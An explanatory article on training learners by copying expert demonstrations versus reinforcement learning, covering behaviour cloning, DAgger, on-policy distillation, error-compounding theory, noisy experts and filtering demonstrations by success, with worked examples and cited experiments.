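# Learning from Expert Demonstrations and from One's Own Attempts: Which Behaviour to Keep in Training Data

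## Copying an expert and learning by trial

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of teaching a machine to act. In imitation learning, the machine gets recordings of someone competent doing the task, and training makes it more likely to do the same. In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine makes its own attempts and receives a score, and training makes the well-scored actions more likely. Engineers use both to train robots, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots, often one after the other on the same system. People learn in both ways too. An apprentice cook, for example, learns by watching the chef and by seeing which of their own dishes turn out well.

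The choice between copying an expert and learning by trial is partly a choice of training data. A recording of an expert contains skill, but also hesitations, personal habits and moves that only an expert can get away with. A record of a beginner's own attempts contains mostly failures. A person watching a skilled colleague picks out the useful parts without much thought, but the standard copying algorithm gives every recorded action equal weight.

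### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to pick its next action, such as a driver's habit of braking when the car ahead brakes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters). It outputs a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the record of one complete attempt, with the situations met and the actions taken in order. For a drive from home to the office, it would include every view through the windscreen and every turn of the wheel. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the trajectory.

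A *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going, such as 1 for passing a driving test or 0 for failing it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up course, distinguishes the reward at a single step from the *return*, the total reward over a trajectory. In many tasks for language models, the only reward comes at the end, based on whether the answer is right or wrong, so that reward equals the return.

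A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert produces for a learner to copy, as when a driving instructor drives the test route while the pupil watches. *On-policy data* are trajectories from the learner's current policy, such as the pupil's drives this week. *Off-policy data* are trajectories from any other policy, such as the instructor's drives or the pupil's drives from last year, when the pupil drove differently.

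For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and a trajectory is a finished answer. When the expert is also a model, researchers call it the *teacher* and call the model that learns from it the *student*.

### Two formulas with one form

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a^*_t$ for the expert's action there, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

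$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose an expert solution has three tokens, and the student currently gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the tokens add about 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss. The third token, which the student would almost never have written, contributes most of the loss and so has the most influence on how training changes the student.

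Behaviour cloning on written solutions is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the same loss with tokens in place of actions, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats SFT as a case of behaviour cloning. At each step of the formula, the student predicts the next token after the expert's text so far, never after its own, which will be important later.

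Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity, the expected return $J(\theta)$: the average score that the policy would get over many attempts. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, derives the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises. The probability of a trajectory is a long product, of the policy's choices and the world's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the world drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is the simplest *policy gradient*:

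$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is its return, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories from the learner's own policy. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The learner acts, multiplies the change for each action by the return of the whole trajectory, and adds up the results. It does not need a model of its environment to do this.

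If a student tries a sum eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula makes every token of the two right attempts more likely, and the other six have no effect. For that one update, reinforcement learning is the same as behaviour cloning on only the student's right attempts.

Developers usually subtract a baseline from the return, which makes the updates less noisy. If the baseline is the average score of the eight attempts, 0.25, the right answers get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training now also makes the wrong answers less likely. This weight is an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that situation.

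Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, set the updates for SFT and reinforcement learning side by side. Both are sums of the same term,

$$\sum_t w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and they differ in two respects. In reinforcement learning the learner produced the action, and the weight $w_t$ depends on how the attempt turned out. In SFT the teacher produced the action, and the weight is always 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects to the constant weight, on the ground that it gives every demonstration the same, maximal advantage however competent the student already is. The remedy there is to subtract the student's current chance of solving the question, so that a demonstration of something the student can already do counts for little.

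*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT update as if the student had produced the data. The reward is then 1 for an exact match with the expert's solution and 0 for anything else, and each match is weighted by one divided by the student's probability of producing that solution. The three-token solution above has a probability of 0.0045, which gives a weight of about 222. The paper attributes SFT's tendency to generalise less well than reinforcement learning to such weights. Rewriting the update doesn't change it, so the algebra alone can't establish that the weights are the cause, but it does show how strongly cloning pushes a student towards expert behaviour that the student would rarely produce itself.

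Neither formula gives a loss that measures skill. A low cloning loss means that the policy predicts the expert's actions well in situations the expert encountered, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. OpenAI notes that the policy-gradient formula holds only for data from the most recent policy, so after one update the loss on the old batch is no longer reliably connected to performance, and a learner that keeps training on that batch usually gets worse.

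### Where each method gets its signal

Demonstrations give a signal at every step, so a thousand-token solution contains a thousand corrections, each attached to the token it applies to. An attempt of the same length that is only marked right or wrong at the end gives one signal. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a student that answers a maths question with "21". The student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. According to the essay, reinforcement learning teaches a roughly fixed number of bits per attempt, while training on a teacher's token-by-token judgement teaches an amount that grows with the attempt's length.

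The student can also learn nothing from the single mark. If all eight attempts at a question fail, the average is zero and so is every weight. Han and colleagues found that a small student model failed all eight attempts on about 9,000 of 57,000 hard maths problems. The teacher succeeded every time on some 2,000 of those, so usable demonstrations existed for problems the student could not learn from by trial. Similarly, in robotics, *Physical AI* reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

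Demonstrations don't cover the situations that learners get themselves into. A driving instructor never drifts onto the verge, so the instructor's drives contain no example of getting off it. A pupil who has only copied those drives has no guidance after a first mistake and may make more as a result. The pupil often drifts onto the verge in practice, so any feedback from practice drives concerns mistakes the pupil makes.

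Thinking Machines Lab explains the trade with chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach. The result bears directly on one's own play, but it arrives once per game and does not single out the moves that decided it. Copying a teacher is like watching a grandmaster. The moves are extremely strong, but they occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach. A coach who grades each of the novice's own moves would avoid both drawbacks, and *on-policy distillation*, in which the student produces the attempts and the teacher scores every token, is the equivalent for language models. The essay sums this up in a small table:

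| Method | Who produces the attempts | How often a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Someone else (off-policy) | Every token (dense) |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner (on-policy) | Once per attempt (sparse) |
| On-policy distillation | The learner (on-policy) | Every token (dense) |

The cloning loss is a dense signal because it provides a correction at every step of a demonstration. It does this whether the expert's action at that step was excellent, pointless or a mistake, so density describes the amount of signal and not its quality.

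### Kinds of filter

A filter on training data is a rule that makes some recorded behaviour count less than the rest, or count differently. Most filters can be written as a choice of the weights $w_t$.

The bluntest rule drops whole trajectories, which gives every step in them a weight of 0. An *outcome filter* keeps a trajectory only if it ended well. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) gives the usual reason, that plain cloning cannot outperform its demonstrations, so one would like to clone only the best behaviour available. A filter can also use predicted success. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), a classifier estimates the chance of success from each situation in a demonstration, and the method discards the demonstration if the average estimate is below a threshold.

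Other filters drop single steps, since a drive that ends at the right address may include a wrong turn, and a failed driving test may include twenty minutes of good driving. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* describes methods that judge each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the current policy would have done. OpenAI's definition of advantage assumes that a particular policy chooses every later action in the trajectory. Entering a wet bend fast may therefore have a high advantage if a rally driver finishes the bend and a very low one if a beginner does. An outcome filter on expert data judges that action only by the rally driver's result.

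Weighting is a softer version of the same idea. Good steps count for more in training and poor ones for less, but most stay in the data. The remaining option is to keep all the data and label it as good or bad. The policy then learns what both kinds of behaviour look like, and the operator asks for good behaviour when using it.

In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared these options on three vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. All the training used the same 5,000 human demonstrations of simulated table-top tasks, with the operators' detours and hesitations left in. The team scored each stretch of ten video frames by how much progress it showed, and each demonstration by the share of its steps that showed any. Filtering kept the better half of the data. Weighting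 counted stretches of fast progress up to twice as much. Labelling added a quality mark from 1 to 5 to the instruction, and in the tests the team always asked for a 5. The team then trained each model further on 24 new tasks and measured how often it succeeded.

No single option was best for all three models. Labelling whole demonstrations came closest, since it beat plain cloning on every model under one of the two definitions of progress. For the strongest model, though, the difference was small (58.0% success against 57.4%), and when the team repeated the training with different random seeds, labelling won six of nine comparisons, tied one and lost two. One of the other models did better with filtering than with labels in every matched comparison. For that model, keeping the best-scoring half of the steps beat keeping a random half by 2.6 percentage points under one definition of progress,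 but lost by 3.0 points under the other. Yan and colleagues add that such scores may undervalue preparation and recovery, which are necessary but bring little immediate progress.

None of these filters changes who produced the data. The best half of an instructor's drives still cover only the situations that an instructor gets into. Filtering expert data can make the weights more sensible, but the data stays off-policy. Filtering becomes a form of reinforcement learning only when it is applied to the learner's own fresh attempts, as with the eight sums.

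### What the evidence has to settle

The formulas do not show when copying is enough. That should depend on the horizon, because a longer task leaves more room for a small error to grow. It should also depend on whether the expert is *realizable*, meaning that the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. A small network may be unable to do everything a large one does, however many demonstrations it gets.

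They also don't establish when a filter helps. Removing poor data leaves less data, and perhaps less variety, so training on the filtered set has to work better than training on either the full set or a random sample as large as the filtered set.

Deciding which behaviour to keep is hardest when a successful attempt is a misleading example. Some attempts succeed by luck, and others succeed through skill that the learner lacks. A filter that checks only outcomes keeps both. For example, a rally driver may take a line through a wet bend that a beginner lacks the skill to follow, but the filter would keep it in the beginner's training data because the car got round.

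## Theory: when copying an expert is enough

Theorists have mostly judged behaviour cloning by how far its performance falls behind the expert's as the horizon grows. For over a decade, the accepted view was that this gap can grow with the square of the horizon unless the learner can query the expert during training. A 2024 result showed that, under certain assumptions, most of the difference between learning with and without queries disappears. Two 2026 papers drop different assumptions to explain why queries still seem to help in practice.

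### How errors compound

The classical argument comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (perfect) and 1. A cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, averaged over the situations in the expert's own trajectories. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in the situations the expert would be in, and the training data covered those. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. After that, the training data may contain nothing relevant. In the worst case the learner pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total. Adding this up over all the steps gives

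$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \cdot T \;=\; \epsilon T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is every step of the task. With 10 steps it is 1. A learner can reach the 100-step bound if it always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99 if it ever reached them. Its average error on the expert's situations is 1 in 100, yet it loses all 100 steps. If the errors instead fall evenly and independently, a learner that never recovers loses about 37 steps on average, while one that recovers immediately after each mistake loses 1.

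Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this pattern in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a program learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track that floats in space. Adding more human laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and did not include recoveries from the kinds of mistakes the program made. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and often stayed there. More demonstrations did not help here either.

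### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts with ordinary cloning on the expert's trajectories. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labelled situations are added to the earlier data, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the learner chooses every action after the first round, and the expert only provides labels.

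In the racing game, DAgger collected one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds its driver never fell off the track. A driver trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which blends a series of policies, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's learner eventually got stuck against obstacles during training, received labels for those situations, and learned to get out of them.

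The guarantee for DAgger depends on how expensive a single mistake is. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now let $\epsilon$ be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Then

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

To see why, imagine a series of 100-step drives. The learner drives all of the first, the first 99 steps of the second, the first 98 of the third, and so on, with the expert finishing each drive, until the expert drives all of the last one. Each drive differs from the next only in who chooses one action. Who chooses matters only when the learner would choose differently from the expert, and then the learner's choice adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Adding up the 100 differences gives the formula. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 2.

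The assumption that $u$ is small is called *recoverability*. It holds on a road with a wide verge, where an expert could return to the lane within seconds. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the trip, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again $\epsilon T^2$. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training and a student that can predict the expert's actions well in all the collected situations.

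### Whole trajectories instead of single steps

The classical bound limits how much performance a learner can lose at a given error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyses how well a learner performs after a given number of demonstrations. It finds that this performance need not depend on the horizon when the learner is trained with the usual log-loss.

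Their argument starts from the fact that a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid s_t) \;=\; -\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid s_t).$$

The product on the right, multiplied by the probabilities of the environment's responses, is the probability that the policy would produce the entire trajectory. Those response probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the cloning loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most likely. Each demonstration then counts as one observation of a complete trajectory, whatever its length.

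A simple case shows why the horizon does not matter. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that training chooses among a million fixed policies, and that one of them is the expert's own. Consider a wrong policy that acts differently from the expert at least once in at least 1% of trajectories. Each demonstration has at least a 1% chance of revealing a difference, and one difference rules the policy out, because the log-loss is infinite when a policy gives zero probability to what the expert did. The chance that this policy remains after 2,000 demonstrations is at most about 2 in a billion, and the chance that any such policy remains is below 0.2%. The calculation is the same whether a trajectory has 10 steps or 10,000.

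The policy that remains also does well when it chooses the actions itself. Up to the first disagreement, the learner's trajectory and the expert's are the same, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Foster and colleagues regard this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step of the proof, because it lets them go from the situations the expert encounters to those the learner encounters without an extra factor of $T$.

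The full theorem also covers students that assign probabilities to several actions. For an expert that always acts the same way, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{student}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. For a task marked right or wrong at the end, $R$ is 1. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within one percentage point of the expert's. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, so the number is only illustrative.

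This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. An average error of 1% per step allows a mistake in every 100-step trajectory, as with the learner that always gets the first step wrong. The new guarantee is much stronger because it limits the share of trajectories that contain any mistake.

The absence of the horizon from the formula depends on several assumptions:

- The total return must stay bounded as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, though still not with its square.
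- The learner must use the same network at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with the horizon, and DAgger can have an advantage.
- The expert must be realizable, so that the student can represent its behaviour exactly.

The guarantee weakens if the expert acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens. Halving the gap can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the return is bounded, the guarantee still does not depend on the horizon.

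Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert questions cannot improve on this in the worst case. They constructed a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, where each mistake is easy to recover from. Every method, with or without questions, loses at least a constant times $T/n$ on it. A rare situation shows why. Suppose one drive in a thousand takes place in fog, and a pupil who doesn't know about fog lights loses a point every minute for the rest of the drive. After a thousand drives, the pupil has about a 37% chance of never having met fog. That chance is the same whether the pupil watched those drives or drove them with an instructor answering questions.

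In their experiments, Foster and colleagues cloned experts trained by reinforcement learning. On a simulated walking robot, the gap to the expert did not grow as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. On an Atari game, it shrank slightly as the horizon increased from 50 to 300. The results for text generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still think that querying the expert probably has real practical benefits, and that the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture them.

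### On-policy distillation as imitation with questions

For language models, the main way to query the expert is on-policy distillation. Like DAgger, it collects the expert's judgement on situations that the student has reached. In DAgger, the expert gives the action it would take, while in on-policy distillation it usually gives the probability that it would have taken the student's action.

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_E$ for the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ for the text before token $t$. The usual loss is

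$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_E(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The loss is high when the student generates tokens that have low probability under the teacher. In the weighted form from the previous section, each token gets a weight of $\log \pi_E - \log \pi_\theta$. If a token has probability 0.5 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, the weight is about +0.59 and the token becomes more likely. If its probability under the teacher is 0.01 instead, the weight is about −3.9 and the token becomes much less likely.

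This loss is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), a measure of how badly one probability distribution accounts for samples from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. *Forward KL* puts the teacher first and averages over the teacher's answers. It equals the supervised fine-tuning loss up to a constant that the student can't change. *Reverse KL* puts the student first and averages over the student's answers, which gives the on-policy distillation loss above.

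Suppose the task is to name a prime number between 10 and 14. The answers 11 and 13 are right, and 12 is wrong. The teacher gives each right answer 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time. The student is too limited to match these probabilities, and can only spread its answers evenly over the three numbers or concentrate on 11.

| | 11 | 12 | 13 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
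| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Even student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Focused student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even student because the focused one almost never answers 13, which the teacher gives half the time, although the even student is wrong a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the focused student, which is wrong only 1% of the time, because its usual answers are ones the teacher also gives. But reverse KL doesn't measure correctness. If the teacher had usually answered 12, which is wrong, the same loss could have led a limited student to settle on 12.

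When the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences are zero at the same policy, so the choice of direction affects the course of training but not its target.

### When the expert makes random mistakes

The theorem by Foster and colleagues compares the student with the expert who produced the data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set a more ambitious target. The student sees only a noisy version of a good expert, but must perform as well as the expert would without the noise. At each step, the noisy expert follows the noise-free policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution.

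With 5% noise and 100 steps, the chance that a trajectory contains no noisy step is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 169. This would matter little if the other 168 trajectories were mostly good, but a noisy action can lead the expert into situations where nothing that follows is informative. For example, a driving instructor who accidentally takes a wrong turn may spend the rest of the recording in the wrong town.

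For cloning on recorded trajectories, adjusted for noise that the learner knows, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the distance from the clean expert is at most a constant times

$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)} \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The distance here is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, applied to whole trajectories. The number $\kappa$ is an upper bound on how much more often the noise picks an action than the policies being compared do, and it can be 1 when those policies are deterministic. With 5% noise and $\kappa = 1$, the factor in front is about 197 for 100 steps and about 33,000 for 200 steps. A student needs that many times more demonstrations for the same guarantee.

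They also construct a problem with three actions where no method that works only from recordings can avoid this kind of growth. With 5% noise and 100 steps, the factor in that problem is about 9, ignoring constants, so 197 may be pessimistic for a task of that length. Both factors still grow exponentially, by about 5% with each extra step.

If the student acts and the noisy expert only comments, a noisy comment spoils one label but does not change what happens next. The factor that converts agreement with the noisy comments into agreement with the clean expert is then $(1+\eta\kappa)/(1-\eta)^2$, which is about 1.16 at 5% noise for any horizon. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm called NAIL whose guarantee requires the number of rounds of questions to grow with $T^2$. Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the required number of rounds, whereas exponential growth would square it.

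Those results assume that the learner knows both the amount of noise and its distribution, which is unrealistic. Another of their theorems drops that assumption for an expert whose clean behaviour is deterministic, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the horizon. The theorem requires the right action to remain more likely than any single wrong one. An expert who makes the same mistake most of the time would not qualify, because the learner could not tell the mistake from the intended behaviour.

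The first experiment used a small language model that added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down each running total. The team made a noisy version of its almost perfect teacher by replacing 20% of the teacher's tokens with random digits. After the first wrong total, all later digits were random. About 1 in 340 written solutions was free of errors, and a model cloned from over a million of them learned nothing useful. Filtering by outcome would not have helped much, because a random final digit is right one time in seven. Only about 1 in 50 of the solutions with a right final answer would have been free of errors.

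More surprisingly, standard on-policy distillation also failed, with either direction of KL. Only training losses based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that with these losses, the student always chooses its most probable token during practice instead of sampling. Sampling adds random errors, and in this set-up the teacher's feedback is useless after any error. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest.

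This kind of noise was deliberately harsh. When the team varied the length from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 20%, cloning deteriorated once most solutions were spoiled. In some milder settings, however, cloning learned faster with a little noise than with clean data. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the errors showed the student some situations off the expert's usual path.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and the student was Gemma 3 with 270 million, which started at 9% accuracy. The team made the noisy teacher by raising its *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where its answers often degenerated into random characters.

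With the teacher at temperature 1, every method that queried the teacher did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the teacher at temperature 4, cloning and standard on-policy distillation both ended at 0%. The NAIL variants ended above the student's original 9%, even though the teacher's complete answers were all wrong. The teacher's next-token predictions still contained some useful information when the preceding text made sense.

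These results support the idea that querying can recover information from a bad set of demonstrations. They are weaker evidence for why on-policy distillation works in practice, because the standard version failed under heavy noise, where its advantage was supposed to appear.

### When the student cannot do what the expert does

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, traced the advantage of querying to realizability instead. They first tested the case where theory predicts no advantage. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student could represent this expert because both had the same network.

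The team did this for three tasks, using models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. The second task used word problems from GSM8K, and the third used harder maths problems from DeepScaleR, with tests that included problems from the AIME school competition. On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers matched the expert. On-policy distillation from the same expert was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

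Supervised fine-tuning did worse when the answers came from elsewhere, falling well short of the expert. For Countdown, the team used the ground-truth solutions in the dataset, and for GSM8K it used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Training on these answers also damaged other skills more. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the GSM8K student lost over 2 percentage points with the large expert and at most half a point with the expert of its own size.

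The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate realizability (whether the student can represent the solutions), because the outside solutions also differ from the reinforcement-learned ones in style and length. Zhang and colleagues also did not run on-policy distillation with the outside experts. For their claim that querying the expert works better in that setting, they rely on earlier studies that distilled large models into small ones.

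In their theory, a perfect expert can be a poor source of examples even when a task has only one step. Suppose each question has three possible answers: a short correct solution that the student cannot produce, a longer correct solution that it can produce, and a wrong solution that it can also produce. The expert gives the short solution 99% of the time and the longer one 1%. The student does not know in advance which of its two options is correct.

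With ten equally common questions, each demonstration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the usable answer to a given question. After 2,000 demonstrations, the student would still have to guess on about 14% of the questions. An outcome filter would remove nothing, because every demonstration is correct. The rally driver's line through the wet bend is another example of this kind.

In general, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives to an answer and the probability that the expert gives to it. Here $C$ is 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that there are problems where every method that learns only from $n$ recorded answers has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times

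$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{n}\right\}.$$

If the student can represent a perfect expert, $C$ can be 1 and the difficulty disappears.

Querying solves the example with one question. The student proposes one of its two answers, and the expert reports its own probability of giving that answer. The probability is 0.01 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so either reply identifies the right answer. The benefit comes from seeing this probability, because in a one-step task the student's behaviour can't lead to new situations, and asking the expert for another sample answer would only produce one more demonstration. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the querying learner more information than Foster and colleagues did, whose expert only names or samples an action.

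The expert's scores help only if they favour answers that succeed for the student. Zhang and colleagues split the score into a part that tracks the reward and a remainder that reflects the expert's other preferences, such as brevity. Their guarantee assumes that, among student policies that score well with the expert, the remainder gives little advantage to those with low reward. When this holds, a policy that scores well with the expert also earns nearly the best reward available to the student.

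Throws at a target area on a plane illustrate the condition. A throw succeeds if it lands above a horizontal line. The expert aims 2 units above the line and 2 units left of centre, with some random scatter. A student that can adjust its aim only up and down copies the expert's height and succeeds 97.7% of the time, as often as the expert. Another student can aim only along a diagonal that runs from lower left to upper right. Its closest match to the expert under reverse KL is to aim at the centre, exactly on the horizontal line, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. Neither student can fully match the expert, but only the second has to give up height to get closer to the expert's leftward aim, which doesn't affect success.

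The choice of teacher also mattered in practice. Zhang and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, one teacher raised the student's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other only to 27.1%. Estimates based on saved versions of the students gave a smaller possible shortfall for the better teacher, as the theory would suggest. These estimates relied on the students' measured accuracy, so they explain the difference after the fact but could not have been used to choose the better teacher in advance.

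A student can do well without closely resembling its teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The models differed by 29 percentage points in how often their answers used the word "wait" and by 30 in the distribution of answer lengths, but by only 5.5 in accuracy. A loss that penalises every difference from the teacher therefore penalises many that have little to do with getting the answer right.

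When the student queries the teacher, however, the teacher can only score answers that the student tries. A beginner who never attempts the right line through the bend gets no feedback on it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a finite number of queries depends mainly on how often the model already produces good answers before training.

### Whether the two explanations compete

The theorems rest on different assumptions:

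| Setting | What the theorem assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classical cloning | A known error rate on the expert's situations | Cost up to $\epsilon T^2$ |
| DAgger | An expert on call, recoverable mistakes, low error on the learner's own situations | Cost up to $uT\epsilon$ |
| Log-loss cloning | A realizable expert, a shared network, a bounded return | No explicit dependence on the horizon |
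| Noisy expert | A realizable clean expert, visible only through noise | Recordings can require exponentially many trajectories, querying polynomially many |
| Expert beyond the student | An expert who rarely shows answers that the student can give | Recordings can be inefficient even for one step, while querying works if scores track reward |

The two 2026 explanations are mathematically compatible. Sriraman and colleagues add noise but still assume realizability, while Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption and include no noise. A small student with an unreliable teacher could have both problems.

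They disagree more about what happens in practice. Sriraman and colleagues want to explain why on-policy distillation beats supervised fine-tuning even when the teacher is a model with the student's architecture that was trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested such teachers and found no advantage for on-policy distillation.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the student is meant to match its teacher or outperform it. If the student can represent a noisy teacher, noise included, Foster and colleagues' theorem applies to that teacher, and cloning can match its performance without an exponential penalty. The penalty arises only when the student is supposed to do better than the teacher it sees. Zhang and colleagues measured whether students matched their teachers, so their experiments do not rule out a benefit from querying for a student meant to outperform its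 teacher.

The early video-game results also have more than one possible explanation. In Mario, the expert could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner used linear classifiers on features of the screen and almost certainly could not represent the expert's policy. The learner's errors compounded, but a more capable learner's errors might not have, even with the same demonstrations.

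Experiments that vary task length and student size could separate the two causes. If noise is responsible, the advantage of querying should grow with task length, and a larger student should not remove it. If the student's limits are responsible, a larger student should reduce the advantage even on long tasks. The GSM8K comparison by Sriraman and colleagues can't distinguish between the two causes, because even at temperature 1 the teacher was nearly four times the student's size and got 40% of the problems wrong.

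## Theory: what keeping only successful examples does

Behaviour cloning copies an expert's failures as well as its successes. An obvious next step is to remove the failures before training, so that the student learns how the expert acts when it succeeds. Whether this improves the student depends on why the expert succeeded, and Bayes' rule makes that dependence precise.

### How a filter changes the probability of each action

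Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that whoever produced the data takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Write $q_\beta(s,a)$ for the chance that the attempt then succeeds, with the same person or program making all the later choices. Among the successful attempts that pass through $s$, the share that took action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\, q_\beta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \beta(a' \mid s)\, q_\beta(s,a')}.$$

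Keeping only the successes multiplies the data source's probability of taking each action by that action's chance of success, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With enough data and a large enough network, a student that clones the successes will choose its actions with these new probabilities. An action that the data source never took stays at probability zero.

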